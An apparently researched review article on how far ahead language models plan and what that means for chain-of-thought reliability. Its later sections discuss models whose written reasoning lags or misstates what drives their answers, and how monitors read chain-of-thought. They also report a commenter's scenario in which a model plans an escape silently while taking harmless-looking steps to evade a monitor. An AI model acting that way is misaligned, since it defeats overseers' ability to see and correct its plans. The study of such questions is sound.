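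People also adjust how far ahead they plan to suit the problem. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* compared people's moves in gem-collecting puzzles with those of programs that planned one to eight steps ahead. The researchers grouped the puzzles by the smallest planning depth that would solve them. In each group, the program with exactly that depth best matched people's initial plans. A single figure for human planning depth is therefore misleading, and the same could be true of language models.

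### When ignoring a forecast makes sense

Chen and colleagues suggest that short-sighted play may be a reasonable response to unreliable predictions. Errors accumulate over imagined moves just as they do over the steps of a solution. If a model updates the board correctly 90 percent of the time, its predicted board is correct only 66 percent of the time after four moves. A model trained to win might learn to give little weight to boards that far ahead.

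Minimax can make errors worse. If ten moves are equally good but each score contains a random error, the player has usually overestimated the move with the highest score. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1, that score is about 1.5 too high on average. Minimax repeatedly takes the highest and lowest scores, so it can carry such errors back to the first move.

Researchers have known since the 1980s that searching deeper can lead to worse decisions, a problem called search pathology. *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* (2013) describes a large class of games in which deeper search makes decisions more random unless it reaches the end of the game. But the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that the problem is uncommon in practice and that chess programs have generally improved by searching deeper.

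According to the review in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022), search pathology is worst when there are many possible moves, when neighboring positions differ greatly in value and when the score has few distinct levels. Four-in-a-row offers up to 36 moves, but a single piece usually affects only a few lines, so most neighboring positions should have similar values. Deeper search also seems to help people in this game. Search pathology alone is therefore probably not a good enough reason to ignore deeper moves here.

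A better reason may be that language models lose track of the board. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) gives examples from a model trained to play tic-tac-toe. In one, the model planned several moves ahead to "force a win" but had the opponent play on an occupied square. It also described the board incorrectly. The paper points out that the move was still optimal, but this is weak evidence of skill because both remaining squares lose against correct play. In another, the model claimed that only one square was empty when six were, and again chose an optimal move.

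If models ignore deep lines because those lines are unreliable, a model should rely on them more when it tracks the board well. Chen and colleagues did not test this. Researchers could check each imagined board for errors and see whether γ is higher on turns without any.

### Other games and planning tasks

Models trained on chess show a similar preference for breadth. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models that write their reasoning entirely in chess moves, so the researchers could read the search tree directly, and rewarded them for solving puzzles. In the two models they compared most closely, with 20 and 50 million parameters, the search widened during training while its maximum depth stayed roughly flat. The models became more likely to include the correct first move in their search and to choose the best move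 they had considered, but they rarely found a complete four-ply solution. The study did not test whether the deeper moves affected which move the models chose.

A chess network can also use future moves without writing them out. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, describes an earlier study of Leela Chess Zero, a specialized chess network. Internal signals associated with future moves influenced its current move, and a probe could identify the best move two turns ahead. A player's written search may therefore overstate or understate how much it looks ahead.

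In other planning tasks, a short-sighted choice can do much more harm than adding an unnecessary line. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B answer questions by following links through a network of facts. They included traps, which were links that looked promising but led away from the answer. A method that chose each link by its immediate score often fell into a trap at the first decision and rarely recovered. It did as well as a method that looked ahead when the researchers forced the correct first link, but every method failed when they forced the trap. However, the researchers had built the short-sighted rule into the method, so the experiment measures the damage such choices cause, not how often a model reasoning freely would make them.

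*LongPuzzleBench* (2026) found a similar weakness in AI agents that solve visual puzzles on a screen. The agents judged moves by the immediate progress they could see and overlooked the options those moves used up. Reminders about the rules, the state of the puzzle and earlier failures changed the agents' behavior but did much less to help them finish the puzzles.

*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) tested reasoning models on simplified versions of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes into place. Performance declined consistently when a solution needed more than 25 moves. That threshold can't be compared directly with a search depth in plies, because a long solution may consist largely of obvious moves. A model could fail by losing its place in the sequence, even if it never had to choose between plausible moves.

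The best evidence that deeper written planning can help comes from card games. In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) generated 50 new betting games and had 12 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, play each other. An AI judge scored 9,778 pieces of written reasoning for planning depth. The researchers also measured how much the best action in each game depended on what happened later.

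In the one-third of games where later play mattered most, reasoning with a higher planning score was associated with larger winnings. The increase in winnings per point on the judge's scale was 0.93 chips larger than in other games. This is substantial, since the best and worst models differed by about three chips per game. The result held when four different judges scored the same reasoning.

This is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that models acted on the deeper plans. A model that understands a game well may write better plans and make better moves for other reasons. The judge also scored planning in general rather than counting plies. But the result suggests that four-in-a-row may understate the value of written look-ahead, since a player can see an unblocked three in a row without any search. In a betting game, a player may learn much less from the current cards about what will matter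 later.

However, the models did not plan noticeably more in the games that rewarded planning. Their planning scores were almost unrelated to the importance of later play, whereas the people collecting gems planned as far ahead as each puzzle required.

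## What lengthens a model's look-ahead?

Small networks looked further ahead when researchers trained them on easier cases first, and took almost no detours when trained only on shortest solutions. Other researchers have changed what a model predicts during training, how many steps it writes down, or the procedure it follows to solve a problem. Some of these changes extend look-ahead inside the network, while others reduce how much look-ahead the network needs.

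### Predicting more than the next token

In ordinary training, nearby words are often enough to predict the next token. Once a solution to the apple problem contains the word "Walter", most of that line is easy to predict. Choosing Walter over Judy's mother is the hard part, but that choice takes only a token or two, which count no more than any others in the average error. A network can therefore reach a low average error while learning little about the choices that require look-ahead. Star graphs are an extreme case because the network can find every node after the first by following a single link.

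In *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict several future tokens at each position. The predictions share most of the network, but each has its own output layers. After training, the model can write one token at a time as usual, without the extra outputs.

Training a model to predict several tokens at a time gives more weight to important choices. Suppose one token is hard to predict and determines the tokens after it, which are otherwise easy. In next-token training, only one prediction requires the model to anticipate that choice. If the model predicts four tokens at a time, the four positions before the choice make ten predictions of it or its consequences. With n tokens, the choice has a weight of n(n + 1)/2, compared with n for an ordinary token.

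Gloeckle and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens of code, varying how many tokens the models predicted at once. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, the next-token model solved 30.0 percent on the first try, the four-token model 33.8 percent, and the eight-token model 30.7 percent. Small models did worse with multi-token training, and models trained on ordinary text did no better with it on multiple-choice questions. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the two-token model was ahead of the next-token model after 200 billion training tokens but behind it after 500 billion, and the four-token model was behind throughout.

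Planning tasks test look-ahead better than programming tasks, because success at programming doesn't show how far ahead a model looks. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026), next-token training stayed at 50 percent accuracy on star graphs, while multi-token training succeeded. Next-token training began to work on binary trees, where the path branches again after the first choice, so the network can't simply follow a chain. This suggests that the chain-following shortcut causes much of the failure on star graphs.

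The gain from multi-token prediction can also be small. *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (2025) used Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks in a required order. With the largest training set, accuracy was 77.94 percent for next-token training, 79.32 percent for a two-token version and 78.37 percent for a three-token version. Further changes to the two-token design raised accuracy to 85.70 percent.

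DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, later included a multi-token prediction module. This isn't evidence that the module improves planning, because multi-token prediction also speeds up text generation. A model can draft several tokens at once and then check them together, which made Gloeckle's models up to three times as fast.

### Predicting the next hidden state

Attention lets a network look back at any earlier token when it needs to, so ordinary training doesn't force any single hidden state to summarize the text so far. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, added that pressure. During training, a small second network receives the current hidden state and the next token, and predicts the next hidden state. The main model learns to produce hidden states that make this prediction possible:

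total error = next-token error + a × hidden-state error + b × mismatch in token probabilities

Here a and b are fixed weights, and the last term compares the tokens implied by the predicted and actual hidden states. The second network is not needed after training.

Teoh and colleagues prove that if the next-token and hidden-state predictions are both perfect, each hidden state must contain everything in the earlier text that helps to predict the rest. The two networks could start from one hidden state and alternately predict the next token and the next hidden state to the end, without rereading the earlier text. A hidden state could meet this condition by storing an unsolved problem, but the second network is small, which should leave most of the solving to the main one.

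They tested the method on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, to make 24 from 90, 8, 20 and 50, one can calculate 90 × 8 = 720, 50 − 20 = 30 and 720 ÷ 30 = 24. With next-token training, the model solved 33.1 percent of the puzzles. The table gives the percentage solved by how far ahead the extra predictions reached.

| Reach of the extra predictions | Multi-token | Next hidden state |
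|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.2 | 54.8 |
| 4 | 49.7 | 57.6 |
| 8 | 57.3 | 58.7 |

Hidden-state prediction had a large advantage at short reach but almost none at a reach of 8. Most arithmetic errors came in the final equation. A model left with 30 and 4 might write "30 − 4 = 24" because its earlier steps were correct but left numbers that could not make the target. One would expect such errors from a model that chooses its first steps without enough look-ahead.

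On star graphs, Teoh's models trained with hidden-state prediction solved nearly every problem, including graphs with two branches of nine nodes and seven branches of six. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis had trained models only on the first node and found no success beyond a depth of five. But Teoh's models trained on whole paths, and the researchers made the extra predictions reach far enough to cover the target, so the result doesn't show that the method works when the distance to the target is unknown.

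Multi-token prediction did not solve all of these graphs, which appears to conflict with *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*. The training data may explain the difference. Teoh and colleagues trained on a fixed set of 200,000 graphs, and they note that two earlier methods had done better in studies that generated new graphs throughout training and used fewer node numbers.

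The benefits for general language models are much less clear. In models with 1.3 billion parameters, the best version raised average accuracy across a range of benchmarks only from 58.82 to 59.21 percent, and was slightly worse at predicting the next token. Because the method adds no layers to the main model, it can't raise the limit on how many dependent calculations fit into one forward pass, and can only train the network to use its existing layers better.

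### Moving written steps inside the network

A model that can solve a problem in writing can sometimes learn to do the same work internally, without writing the steps. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) train models to do this in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, using a method they call stepwise internalization. To multiply 12 by 34, a model first learns to write the partial products, 48 and 360, before the answer, 408. The researchers then remove the written steps one token at a time, starting with the first, and train the model further after each removal, until it has to give the answer immediately. Each removal requires the model to do only a little more of the work internally.

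With this training, GPT-2 Small, which has only 12 layers, multiplied two nine-digit numbers correctly 99 percent of the time, compared with 0 percent when it was trained directly on the answers. The written solutions had about 246 tokens, but the network didn't necessarily learn to perform 246 steps in sequence. It can calculate many of the partial products in parallel, since they don't depend on one another.

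On seven-digit numbers, accuracy was lower when the researchers removed tokens from the written steps twice as fast or started at the end. The model never fully internalized multiplication of eleven-digit numbers.

Results on GSM8K word problems were also weaker. Mistral 7B solved 68 percent with written steps, 51 percent after internalization and 38 percent after direct training. For Phi-3, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, the figures were 74, 31 and 28 percent, so internalization was barely better than direct training.

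*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) analyzes the idea mathematically using the parity task, which general models failed when they had to answer immediately. A network can combine 16 digits in pairs, then the 8 results in pairs, and so on until one remains. This takes four rounds, while writing out the intermediate results one at a time takes 15 steps. The training replaces the written steps with zeros, in growing blocks that match these rounds.

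A star graph is a harder test because the solver has to find a path as well as calculate. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis trained their small eight-layer network to write the path back from the target, then removed the written nodes one by one. The table shows the branch counts at which the network succeeded.

| Depth | With the path written out | After internalization |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 10 | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
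| 4 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2 |
| 5 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 10 | 2 |
| 6 | 2, 3, 4, 10 | 2 |
| 7 | not reported | none |

Internalizing the search took the network from depth three to depth six, but only on graphs with two branches. At depth five, it could write out the path for every number of branches, but it failed to internalize the search on graphs with three or more. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis attribute this to the network's limited capacity. The network has only 1.6 million parameters, so the result doesn't show whether a large model would have the same difficulty.

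### Working backward from the question

Researchers can also leave the network unchanged and give it smaller decisions to make. *LAMBADA* (Kazemi, Kim and colleagues, 2022) used Google's PaLM to solve logic problems by working backward from the goal. For example, to decide whether Eric is nice, the system looks for a rule that concludes someone is nice. It then turns the rule's conditions, such as being rough, into new goals and repeats this until it reaches the given facts.

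PaLM performs four tasks in this system. It checks whether a fact settles the current goal, selects rules that could establish the goal, lists the conditions of a rule and checks for negation. An ordinary program controls which task comes next and tries another rule when one fails. PaLM never has to predict where a chain of deductions will lead, so the system can solve deeper problems without the model looking further ahead.

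On problems requiring up to five steps, the system was 44 percent more accurate, in relative terms, than chain of thought. It also needed far fewer calls to the model than a method that worked forward from the facts and often derived the same fact more than once.

Prompting PaLM to write its chain of thought backward produced accuracy similar to that of an ordinary chain of thought but considerably worse proofs. This may be because several rules can lead to the same conclusion, and a single backward chain cannot recover from choosing the wrong one. In a star graph, each node has only one path back to the center, which may help explain why written backtracking worked there even at a depth of 20. The star-graph models had also trained on the procedure, whereas PaLM saw only a few examples in its prompt.

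### Showing a model how to search

A model has less need to recognize a bad sequence of moves in advance if it can abandon that sequence and try another. Sel, Jia and Jin (2025), in *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them*, gave models worked examples that included dead ends and returns to earlier positions. An improved version of the method also restated the current position at intervals, so the model didn't have to work it out from a long list of moves. The table gives the percentage of Blocksworld problems solved.

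| Model | Ordinary chain of thought | Search examples | Improved version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35 | 45 | 82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6 | 17 | 52 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 25 | 35 | 77 |

On a task about delivering packages by truck and airplane, GPT-4 improved from 14 to 24 and then to 80 percent.

The examples didn't have to show intelligent search. In the improved version, the researchers built them by jumping at random among failed attempts and ending with a successful one. On a number puzzle called the Game of 24, accuracy was 70 percent with examples of random search and 71 percent with examples guided by human intuition. The random examples therefore probably contributed little to the large gains in Blocksworld, and the restated positions are the likely cause. If so, the prompt mainly helped models keep track of the blocks rather than look further ahead. It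 barely helped the smallest Llama model, which may have been unable to follow the procedure.

### Carrying values back from later positions

In four-in-a-row, the later moves that language models wrote out had little effect on their choices. A search program can make the choice of move depend on later positions. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 2.7 billion parameters on board games. Given a position and a move, the model can produce the new position, list the legal moves and estimate each one's chance of winning.

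In external search, a separate program explores promising lines of play, asks the model to evaluate each new position and uses the result to update the value of every earlier move in that line. The model's estimated chess rating was 2923 Elo without search, 2988 with 100 rounds of search and 3209 with 2,000 rounds. Positions several moves away affected the model's play, but the separate program carried their values back to the earlier moves.

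For internal search, the researchers trained the model to write out a tree of moves and replies, evaluate the final positions, carry the values back up the tree and choose a move, all in one response. It played better as the researchers let it write larger trees, up to four moves wide and two levels deep. In one example, the model initially preferred a losing move, then found the only winning one after writing out the replies.

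This model had two advantages over the general models playing four-in-a-row. It updated the chess board correctly in at least 99.6 percent of test positions, so the boards it predicted were reliable. It had also learned from position values supplied by Stockfish, a powerful chess program. Schultz and colleagues note that most tasks lack such a source of values, and that it is still unclear how a model should score the intermediate steps of a general conversation.

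### Rewarding look-ahead

Reinforcement learning could in principle teach a model to look ahead by rewarding the results. In chess-puzzle experiments by Shen and colleagues, it improved the replies that models predicted but did not deepen their search. The researchers suggest adding examples of deeper, more systematic search to the training before reinforcement learning.

The choice of tasks also matters. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to teach agents to act on what they believe about hidden information, with help from a teacher program that looks ahead. To measure the value of look-ahead, the researchers had the teacher play 756 games alone. It found the right answer in 97.5 percent of them when it looked ahead to choose its steps and in 56.2 percent when it chose them at random. With look-ahead, it also needed about a third as many steps.

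These figures come from a program that knows the exact probabilities, so they don't show how much look-ahead a language model would learn. The benefit also varied widely between games. In Minesweeper, look-ahead raised accuracy from 10.7 to 83.0 percent. In three games about objects on a table, random steps reached the right answer every time and as quickly as look-ahead did, so an agent could earn full reward without learning to look ahead.

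## What does limited look-ahead mean for the reliability of chain-of-thought?

A chain of thought can end in the right answer and still be a poor guide to how the model reached it. In the longer apple problem, a model that takes the detour through Judy's mother gets the right answer, 9, but writes one unnecessary line. A second model might remember the answer from an identical problem in its training data and then write a solution with no unnecessary lines, but that solution wouldn't show where the 9 came from. Limited look-ahead could affect whether the answer is right, whether the steps are necessary, and whether the text shows what produced the answer, and the evidence is different for each.

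### Right answers after wrong turns

Imagine a problem that needs five steps, and a model that is more likely to take a detour when the answer is further away. These rates are invented:

| Distance to the answer | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a detour | 30% | 25% | 20% | 10% | 5% |

The chance of a solution with no detour is

0.70 × 0.75 × 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.36.

Nearly two-thirds of the solutions contain a detour, although the model chooses well at least 70 percent of the time at every step. If each detour adds one line and returns the model to the same choice, the solutions average about 1.2 unnecessary lines but still reach the right answer.

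A detour ruins the answer only if the model fails to return from it. If p is the chance of a detour and r is the chance of returning from one, the chance that the model eventually takes the useful step is

(1 − p) / (1 − pr).

Multiplying these chances over all the steps gives the chance of reaching the answer. The table also includes a 20-step problem, where the chance of a detour stays at 30 percent at every distance beyond five steps.

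| Chance of returning from a detour | Success on 5 steps | Success on 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 58% | 3% |
| 95% | 94% | 69% |
| 99% | 99% | 93% |

The model's look-ahead is the same in every row, so the difference comes entirely from its ability to recover. In the apple problem, recovery is easy because the mother's number is true and Walter's premise is still available. Recovery is harder when a bad move uses up something the solution needs later. The early models that Saparov and He tested also became less likely to return to the correct route the longer they stayed off it.

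A model can check the result of a step instead of predicting it. For example, a model that writes a program and runs it can discover that a change doesn't work, even if it could not have predicted the failure. This helps explain how models with short look-ahead can complete long tasks.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of such tasks by how long they take skilled people. It fits a curve to a model's success rates on tasks of different lengths to estimate the model's 50 percent time horizon, the task length at which it should succeed half the time. This length is in human working time, and the model may finish much sooner. In May 2026, METR added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its regularly updated page of results, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks then in use. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues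 (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models are improving rapidly at work relevant to AI research and that their abilities are becoming harder to measure.

A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems, so nobody could plan all the work in advance. According to METR, a thousand one-hour math problems would not count as a thousand-hour task. METR's first paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), attributes much of their growth to models' greater reliability and better ability to adapt to mistakes.

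Suppose a task involves 1,000 choices, and the model takes a detour at one in ten of them. By the formula above, it would take about 111 detours per completed task, and it could still finish half of such tasks if it returned from 99.4 percent of its detours. These numbers are only an illustration, because METR doesn't count choices, but they show that short look-ahead at each step does not by itself limit the length of task a model can complete.

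Real failures are less random than this calculation assumes. GPT-5 had a time horizon of a little over two hours, but on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. A model that always fails at a task is probably missing something the task requires, and more attempts would not supply it.

Recovery is also harder without a clear test of success. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review, describes a task in which models had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. According to the article, reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. For the same reason, a model working on such a task gets fewer signs that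 it has made a mistake.

### Finding the few tokens that matter

If a model mostly plans only its next step, most of its tokens will be easy continuations of what it has just written. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu and colleagues propose that a few decisive positions limit the reliability of the whole chain. They tested whether the model's uncertainty at those positions predicts which answers are wrong.

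A common measure of uncertainty is perplexity, which is higher when the model gave lower probabilities to the tokens it wrote. Averaging over a whole chain can hide a risky choice. Suppose two chains each have 7,000 tokens, and the model gave all but ten tokens in each chain a probability of 99 percent. It gave the other ten a probability of 90 percent in the first chain and 30 percent in the second. The average uncertainty per token, measured by the negative logarithm of the probability, is only 15 percent higher in the second chain. Averaged over just the 100 least certain tokens, it is more than six times as high.

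Xu and colleagues applied this idea to Qwen3-32B, whose chains averaged more than 7,000 tokens. They scored each measure by its AUROC, the probability that it assigns higher certainty to a randomly chosen chain with a right answer than to a randomly chosen chain with a wrong one. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect. The table gives averages over eight tasks.

| Measure | All tokens | 100 least certain tokens |
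|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Entropy | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Self-certainty | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Self-certainty measures how far those probabilities are from being equal.

The improvement did not appear on every test. Perplexity's AUROC rose from 0.74 to 0.90 on a set of logic puzzles but fell slightly on MATH, from 0.93 to 0.92. Entropy's AUROC on MATH fell from 0.92 to 0.70. On MuSR, another reasoning test, both measures stayed close to chance. A user could therefore rank answers by confidence with some success, but would first have to check that the method works for that kind of problem.

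These results also don't depend on short look-ahead. A model that had planned its entire solution would still write many predictable words, and averaging over them would hide its uncertainty.

In a second experiment, on the 7-billion-parameter model they had trained for these tasks, Xu and colleagues used their answer probe to choose the positions. With only five positions, average AUROC was 0.69, compared with 0.60 for the best measure over the whole chain. However, the method picked the positions where the probe was most certain of the answer, mostly near the end. It may therefore measure how confident the model was after it finished reasoning, which is useful but doesn't identify the weakest step.

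### Skipping the chain or stopping it early

A step can be unnecessary because it contributes nothing to a proof of the answer, like the line about Judy's mother, or because it comes after the model has settled on an answer. Removing steps of the second kind saves computation and shows how often a model writes more than it needs to.

Xu and colleagues tried to skip the chain of thought on easy questions. They let the model write five tokens, then used a probe to predict its answer. If the prediction was confident enough, meaning its entropy was below a fixed threshold, they stopped the chain and had the model answer immediately. They scaled entropy so that 0 means complete certainty and 1 means that all 20 possible answer tokens are equally likely. At a threshold of 0.1, the probe had to give one answer a probability of at least 91 percent.

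| Model and threshold | Chains skipped, CommonsenseQA | Chains skipped, average of all tasks | Change in average accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, 0.1 | 16.2% | 2.8% | −0.03 |
| Qwen3-32B, 0.2 | 28.8% | 6.2% | −0.37 |
| Trained 7B model, 0.1 | 40.2% | 13.3% | −0.47 |
| Trained 7B model, 0.2 | 65% | 21.6% | −1.42 |

Qwen3-32B lost about one correct answer for every 90 chains it skipped at the stricter threshold, and about one for every 17 at the looser one. The method saved little overall because confident early guesses were rare on most of the tasks. It also works only when the possible answers are known in advance, so the researchers present it as a proof of concept.

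Other researchers let the chain begin and stop it once the answer seems settled. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (*Reasoning Theater*, 2026) trained probes to predict DeepSeek-R1's final answer from its hidden states up to that point in the chain. On MMLU exam questions, stopping when the probe was 95 percent confident saved 68 percent of the tokens and kept 97 percent of the model's accuracy. On the harder GPQA-Diamond questions, an 80 percent threshold saved half the tokens and also kept 97 percent of the accuracy. Scalena and colleagues shortened chains by up to 55 percent in a similar way, with a negligible effect on performance.

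The lost 3 percent matters to anyone who needs the most reliable answer. One question in the study by Boppana and colleagues was what a line of code would print in Python 3. DeepSeek-R1 first favored the Python 2 answer, and the probe's confidence in that answer reached 90 percent. At step 38, the model compared the two versions and changed its answer. Stopping the chain at 90 percent confidence would have prevented this correction, so later steps can occasionally catch a mistake even if they are useless in most chains.

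### When a model settles on its answer

Researchers knew before reasoning models arrived that a written explanation could leave out the real cause of an answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) arranged the solved examples in a prompt so that the correct option was always (A). Models then tended to choose (A) on new questions and wrote plausible explanations that did not mention the pattern. A reader would look for a mistake in the reasoning, although the order of the options in the examples had caused the answer.

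That experiment shows that an explanation can be misleading, but it doesn't show when the model chose its answer. To find out, Boppana and colleagues used their probe, forced the model to answer partway through its chain of thought, and asked another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whether the text so far indicated an answer. If the first two methods reveal the final answer long before Gemini can find it in the text, the model is writing as though it were still undecided.

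On 215 of 522 MMLU questions, the probe was at least 90 percent confident in DeepSeek-R1's final answer from start to finish. When asked what the term "New World Order" meant, the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence did not change.

The text lagged less behind the hidden states on GPQA-Diamond than on MMLU. The researchers compared how quickly the probe and Gemini improved over a chain. A difference near zero means that the answer became readable in the text at about the same rate as in the hidden states. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so that model's text still lagged behind its hidden states on hard questions.

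An early answer on MMLU is compatible with short look-ahead, because many of the questions test recall. Some decisions about what to do next also form early. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, used a probe to predict whether a reasoning model would call an external tool, such as a search engine. In some cases, the probe succeeded before the model had written any reasoning. When they changed the hidden states to favor the opposite decision, the model's behavior flipped in 7 to 79 percent of examples, depending on the model and test. The chain of thought then often gave reasons for the new decision rather than against it.

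Calculations can also come too late to affect the answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) describes a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that had to find which of five runners had the highest average speed. After the first step, its probability for the final answer was already 0.97. It then did ten more steps of correct calculations, which changed that probability by at most 0.03. The problem comes from a public test, so the model may have remembered the answer. The model did not find the answer through these later calculations, though a reader can still use them to verify it.

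Small models solving arithmetic problems seem to need their written steps. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) stopped Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters after each step of a GSM8K solution, asked for the answer, and found that it was not determined early. When the models were instead given the beginning of a correct solution, their accuracy after the earliest steps was about a twentieth of their accuracy with the full solution, and it rose with each step.

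When the same models instead read a finished solution that stated an answer, they tended to copy that answer, whatever the preceding steps implied. This can mislead researchers who test whether steps matter by inserting errors into them. If the correct answer still appears at the end, the model may repeat it, and the steps will seem irrelevant even though the model needed them to produce the answer originally.

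The choice of probe also affects how early a decision can be detected. Boppana and colleagues found that probes that read one token at a time performed near chance, while probes that combined information from the whole text so far succeeded. A single-token probe may therefore detect a decision later than the model made it.

### Does a need to write make the text trustworthy?

Researchers who monitor AI systems hope to detect bad plans by reading a model's chain of thought. Studies of limited look-ahead have drawn opposite conclusions about this approach. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis found that models could plan only a few steps ahead without writing. They argue that if similar limits apply to other kinds of reasoning, models may have to write down any plan that requires many coordinated steps, unless training has explicitly taught them to carry it out internally. A monitor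 could then read the plan. Chen and colleagues, who found that deep lines of play had little influence on models' moves, warn that monitors relying on written reasoning may miss what drives a model's behavior.

Both can be right because they concern different claims. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis argue that a model must write down at least part of a deep plan before acting on it, which does not imply that a model acts on every deep plan it writes.

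The tasks also differ in whether a model has to rely on what it writes. In a star graph, each branch looks equally good from the center, so a model that can't trace a long path internally has to write out the trace and use it. In four-in-a-row, a model can find a reasonable move by judging the board right after each candidate move. It can also write out the opponent's replies, but it doesn't have to base its choice on them. The deletion experiment fits this, since the models' moves depended on their text, but mainly on its shallow parts.

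Suppose the depth limit holds and models can't solve a certain kind of problem without writing out the steps. If a model's text contains no such steps, the model probably did not carry out a plan of that kind. A written plan is weaker evidence that the model carried one out, because a reader still has to check whether the model followed it.

A simple first test of whether a model needs its chain of thought is to have it answer without one. Qwen3-32B performed at chance on Parity without a chain of thought but solved most of the problems with one, so the written count must have contributed. It answered most MMLU questions correctly either way, so for those it could have reached the same answer without the text. Researchers can then change an intermediate result and check whether the rest of the solution changes to match.

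A model that needs extra tokens may not need them to be informative. Models also did better when the extra tokens were meaningless filler, so a benefit from extra tokens doesn't prove that the tokens contain the reasoning. However, filler can't replace a long chain of dependent steps.

### Longer unwritten reasoning in newer models

The case for monitoring chain-of-thought is weaker if models can do more without writing out their reasoning. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and colleagues used METR's method of measuring tasks by how long they take humans, but made models answer without a chain of thought. They found that the length of task models could complete with 50% success had doubled roughly every year, and was about 3 minutes for GPT-5.5.

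*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a follow-up from September 2026, ran the same tests on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and estimated a time horizon of roughly 15 to 40 minutes without chain-of-thought. The researchers used a system prompt to instruct the model to answer immediately, and they recorded no hidden reasoning tokens.

The estimate depends heavily on an assumption about harder problems. Astra got at least 98 percent of the answers right on ten of the 37 sets of problems, which left too few hard ones to show its limit. The researchers added ten imaginary sets that would take people between 2 and 96 hours and assumed Astra would solve none of them. On the tests with short answers, this lowered the estimate from 2.5 hours to about 19 minutes. Leaving out the sets Astra had nearly mastered gave about 9 minutes.

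The individual results are firmer. Astra solved every problem in a test of chained lookups, including chains of ten, where GPT-5.5 had solved 63 percent. Accuracy rose from 28 to 92 percent on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles, but only from 25 to 31 percent on Sudoku. Adding 500 filler numbers raised Astra's score on competition mathematics by a further 12 percentage points.

One commenter on these results argued that a person could think about escaping and choose harmless-looking first steps in even four minutes of unwritten planning, and that a model could repeat such planning many times during a long task. Another replied that 15 to 60 minutes would not be enough to plan an ambitious project or evade a good monitor, assuming the companies were competent and the measurements genuine. This commenter still found the trend extremely concerning.

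The time a task takes a person doesn't show how many dependent steps it has, and following a chain of ten lookups is different from finding which of several branches leads to a target. Testing Astra on deeper star graphs than GPT-5.4 could solve would show more directly whether it has passed the limit that Xu, Jettkant and Ruis found.
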